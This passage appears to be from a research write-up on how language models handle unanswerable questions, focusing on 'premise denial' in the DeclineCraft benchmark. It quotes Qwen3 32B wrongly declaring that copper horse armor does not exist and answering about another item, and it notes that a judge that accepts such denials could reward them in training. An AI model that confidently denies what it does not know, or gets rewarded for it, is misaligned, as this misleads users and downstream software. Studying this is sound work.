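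These tests all used general-purpose models. *DeclineCraft* tested Trust-Align and Abstain-R1 only with a single search, so it doesn't show whether abstention training would prevent the decline. *To Answer or to Abstain* trains search agents to abstain, but it has no unanswerable test questions, so it doesn't show this either.

### Declaring that an unknown item doesn't exist

Some models deny that the item in the question exists, rather than abstaining or inventing an answer outright. *DeclineCraft* calls this premise denial. When asked how many armor points copper horse armor provides, Qwen3 32B replied that the armor was not a recognised item in the game and would therefore provide 0 points, then gave the value for golden horse armor instead.

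A player who has just seen copper horse armor in the game would notice the mistake, but a software agent that passes the answer on to another program might not. Premise denials made up 32.4% of responses to the unanswerable questions without documents, 13.8% with one search and 17.5% with repeated search. Correct abstention fell by 10 points between one search and repeated search. The increase in premise denials accounts for roughly 4 of those points, and attempted answers account for most of the rest.

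Reasoning before answering made models more likely to deny a question's premise instead of abstaining. The researchers ran 13 models with and without extended reasoning on the same questions. Without documents, reasoning turned 372 abstentions into premise denials and only 51 premise denials into abstentions. With one search, the figures were 315 and 133, but the average effect on correct abstention was close to zero, partly because reasoning also led most of the Qwen3 models to abstain on questions they tried to answer without it.

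A model should deny a question's premise when the context contradicts it, as in RefusalBench's false-premise cases. In *DeclineCraft*, however, the context doesn't mention the item the question asks about. A model trained only on false-premise cases might learn to deny anything unfamiliar, and neither benchmark tests for this. If a judge model accepts "there is no such item" as an abstention during training, the reward also reinforces premise denial. A check for a specific statement that the evidence is missing would not reward that answer.

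*DeclineCraft*'s prompt did not include a warning that the game might contain items newer than the model's knowledge. Adding one would be easy, but the researchers have not tested whether it reduces premise denial.
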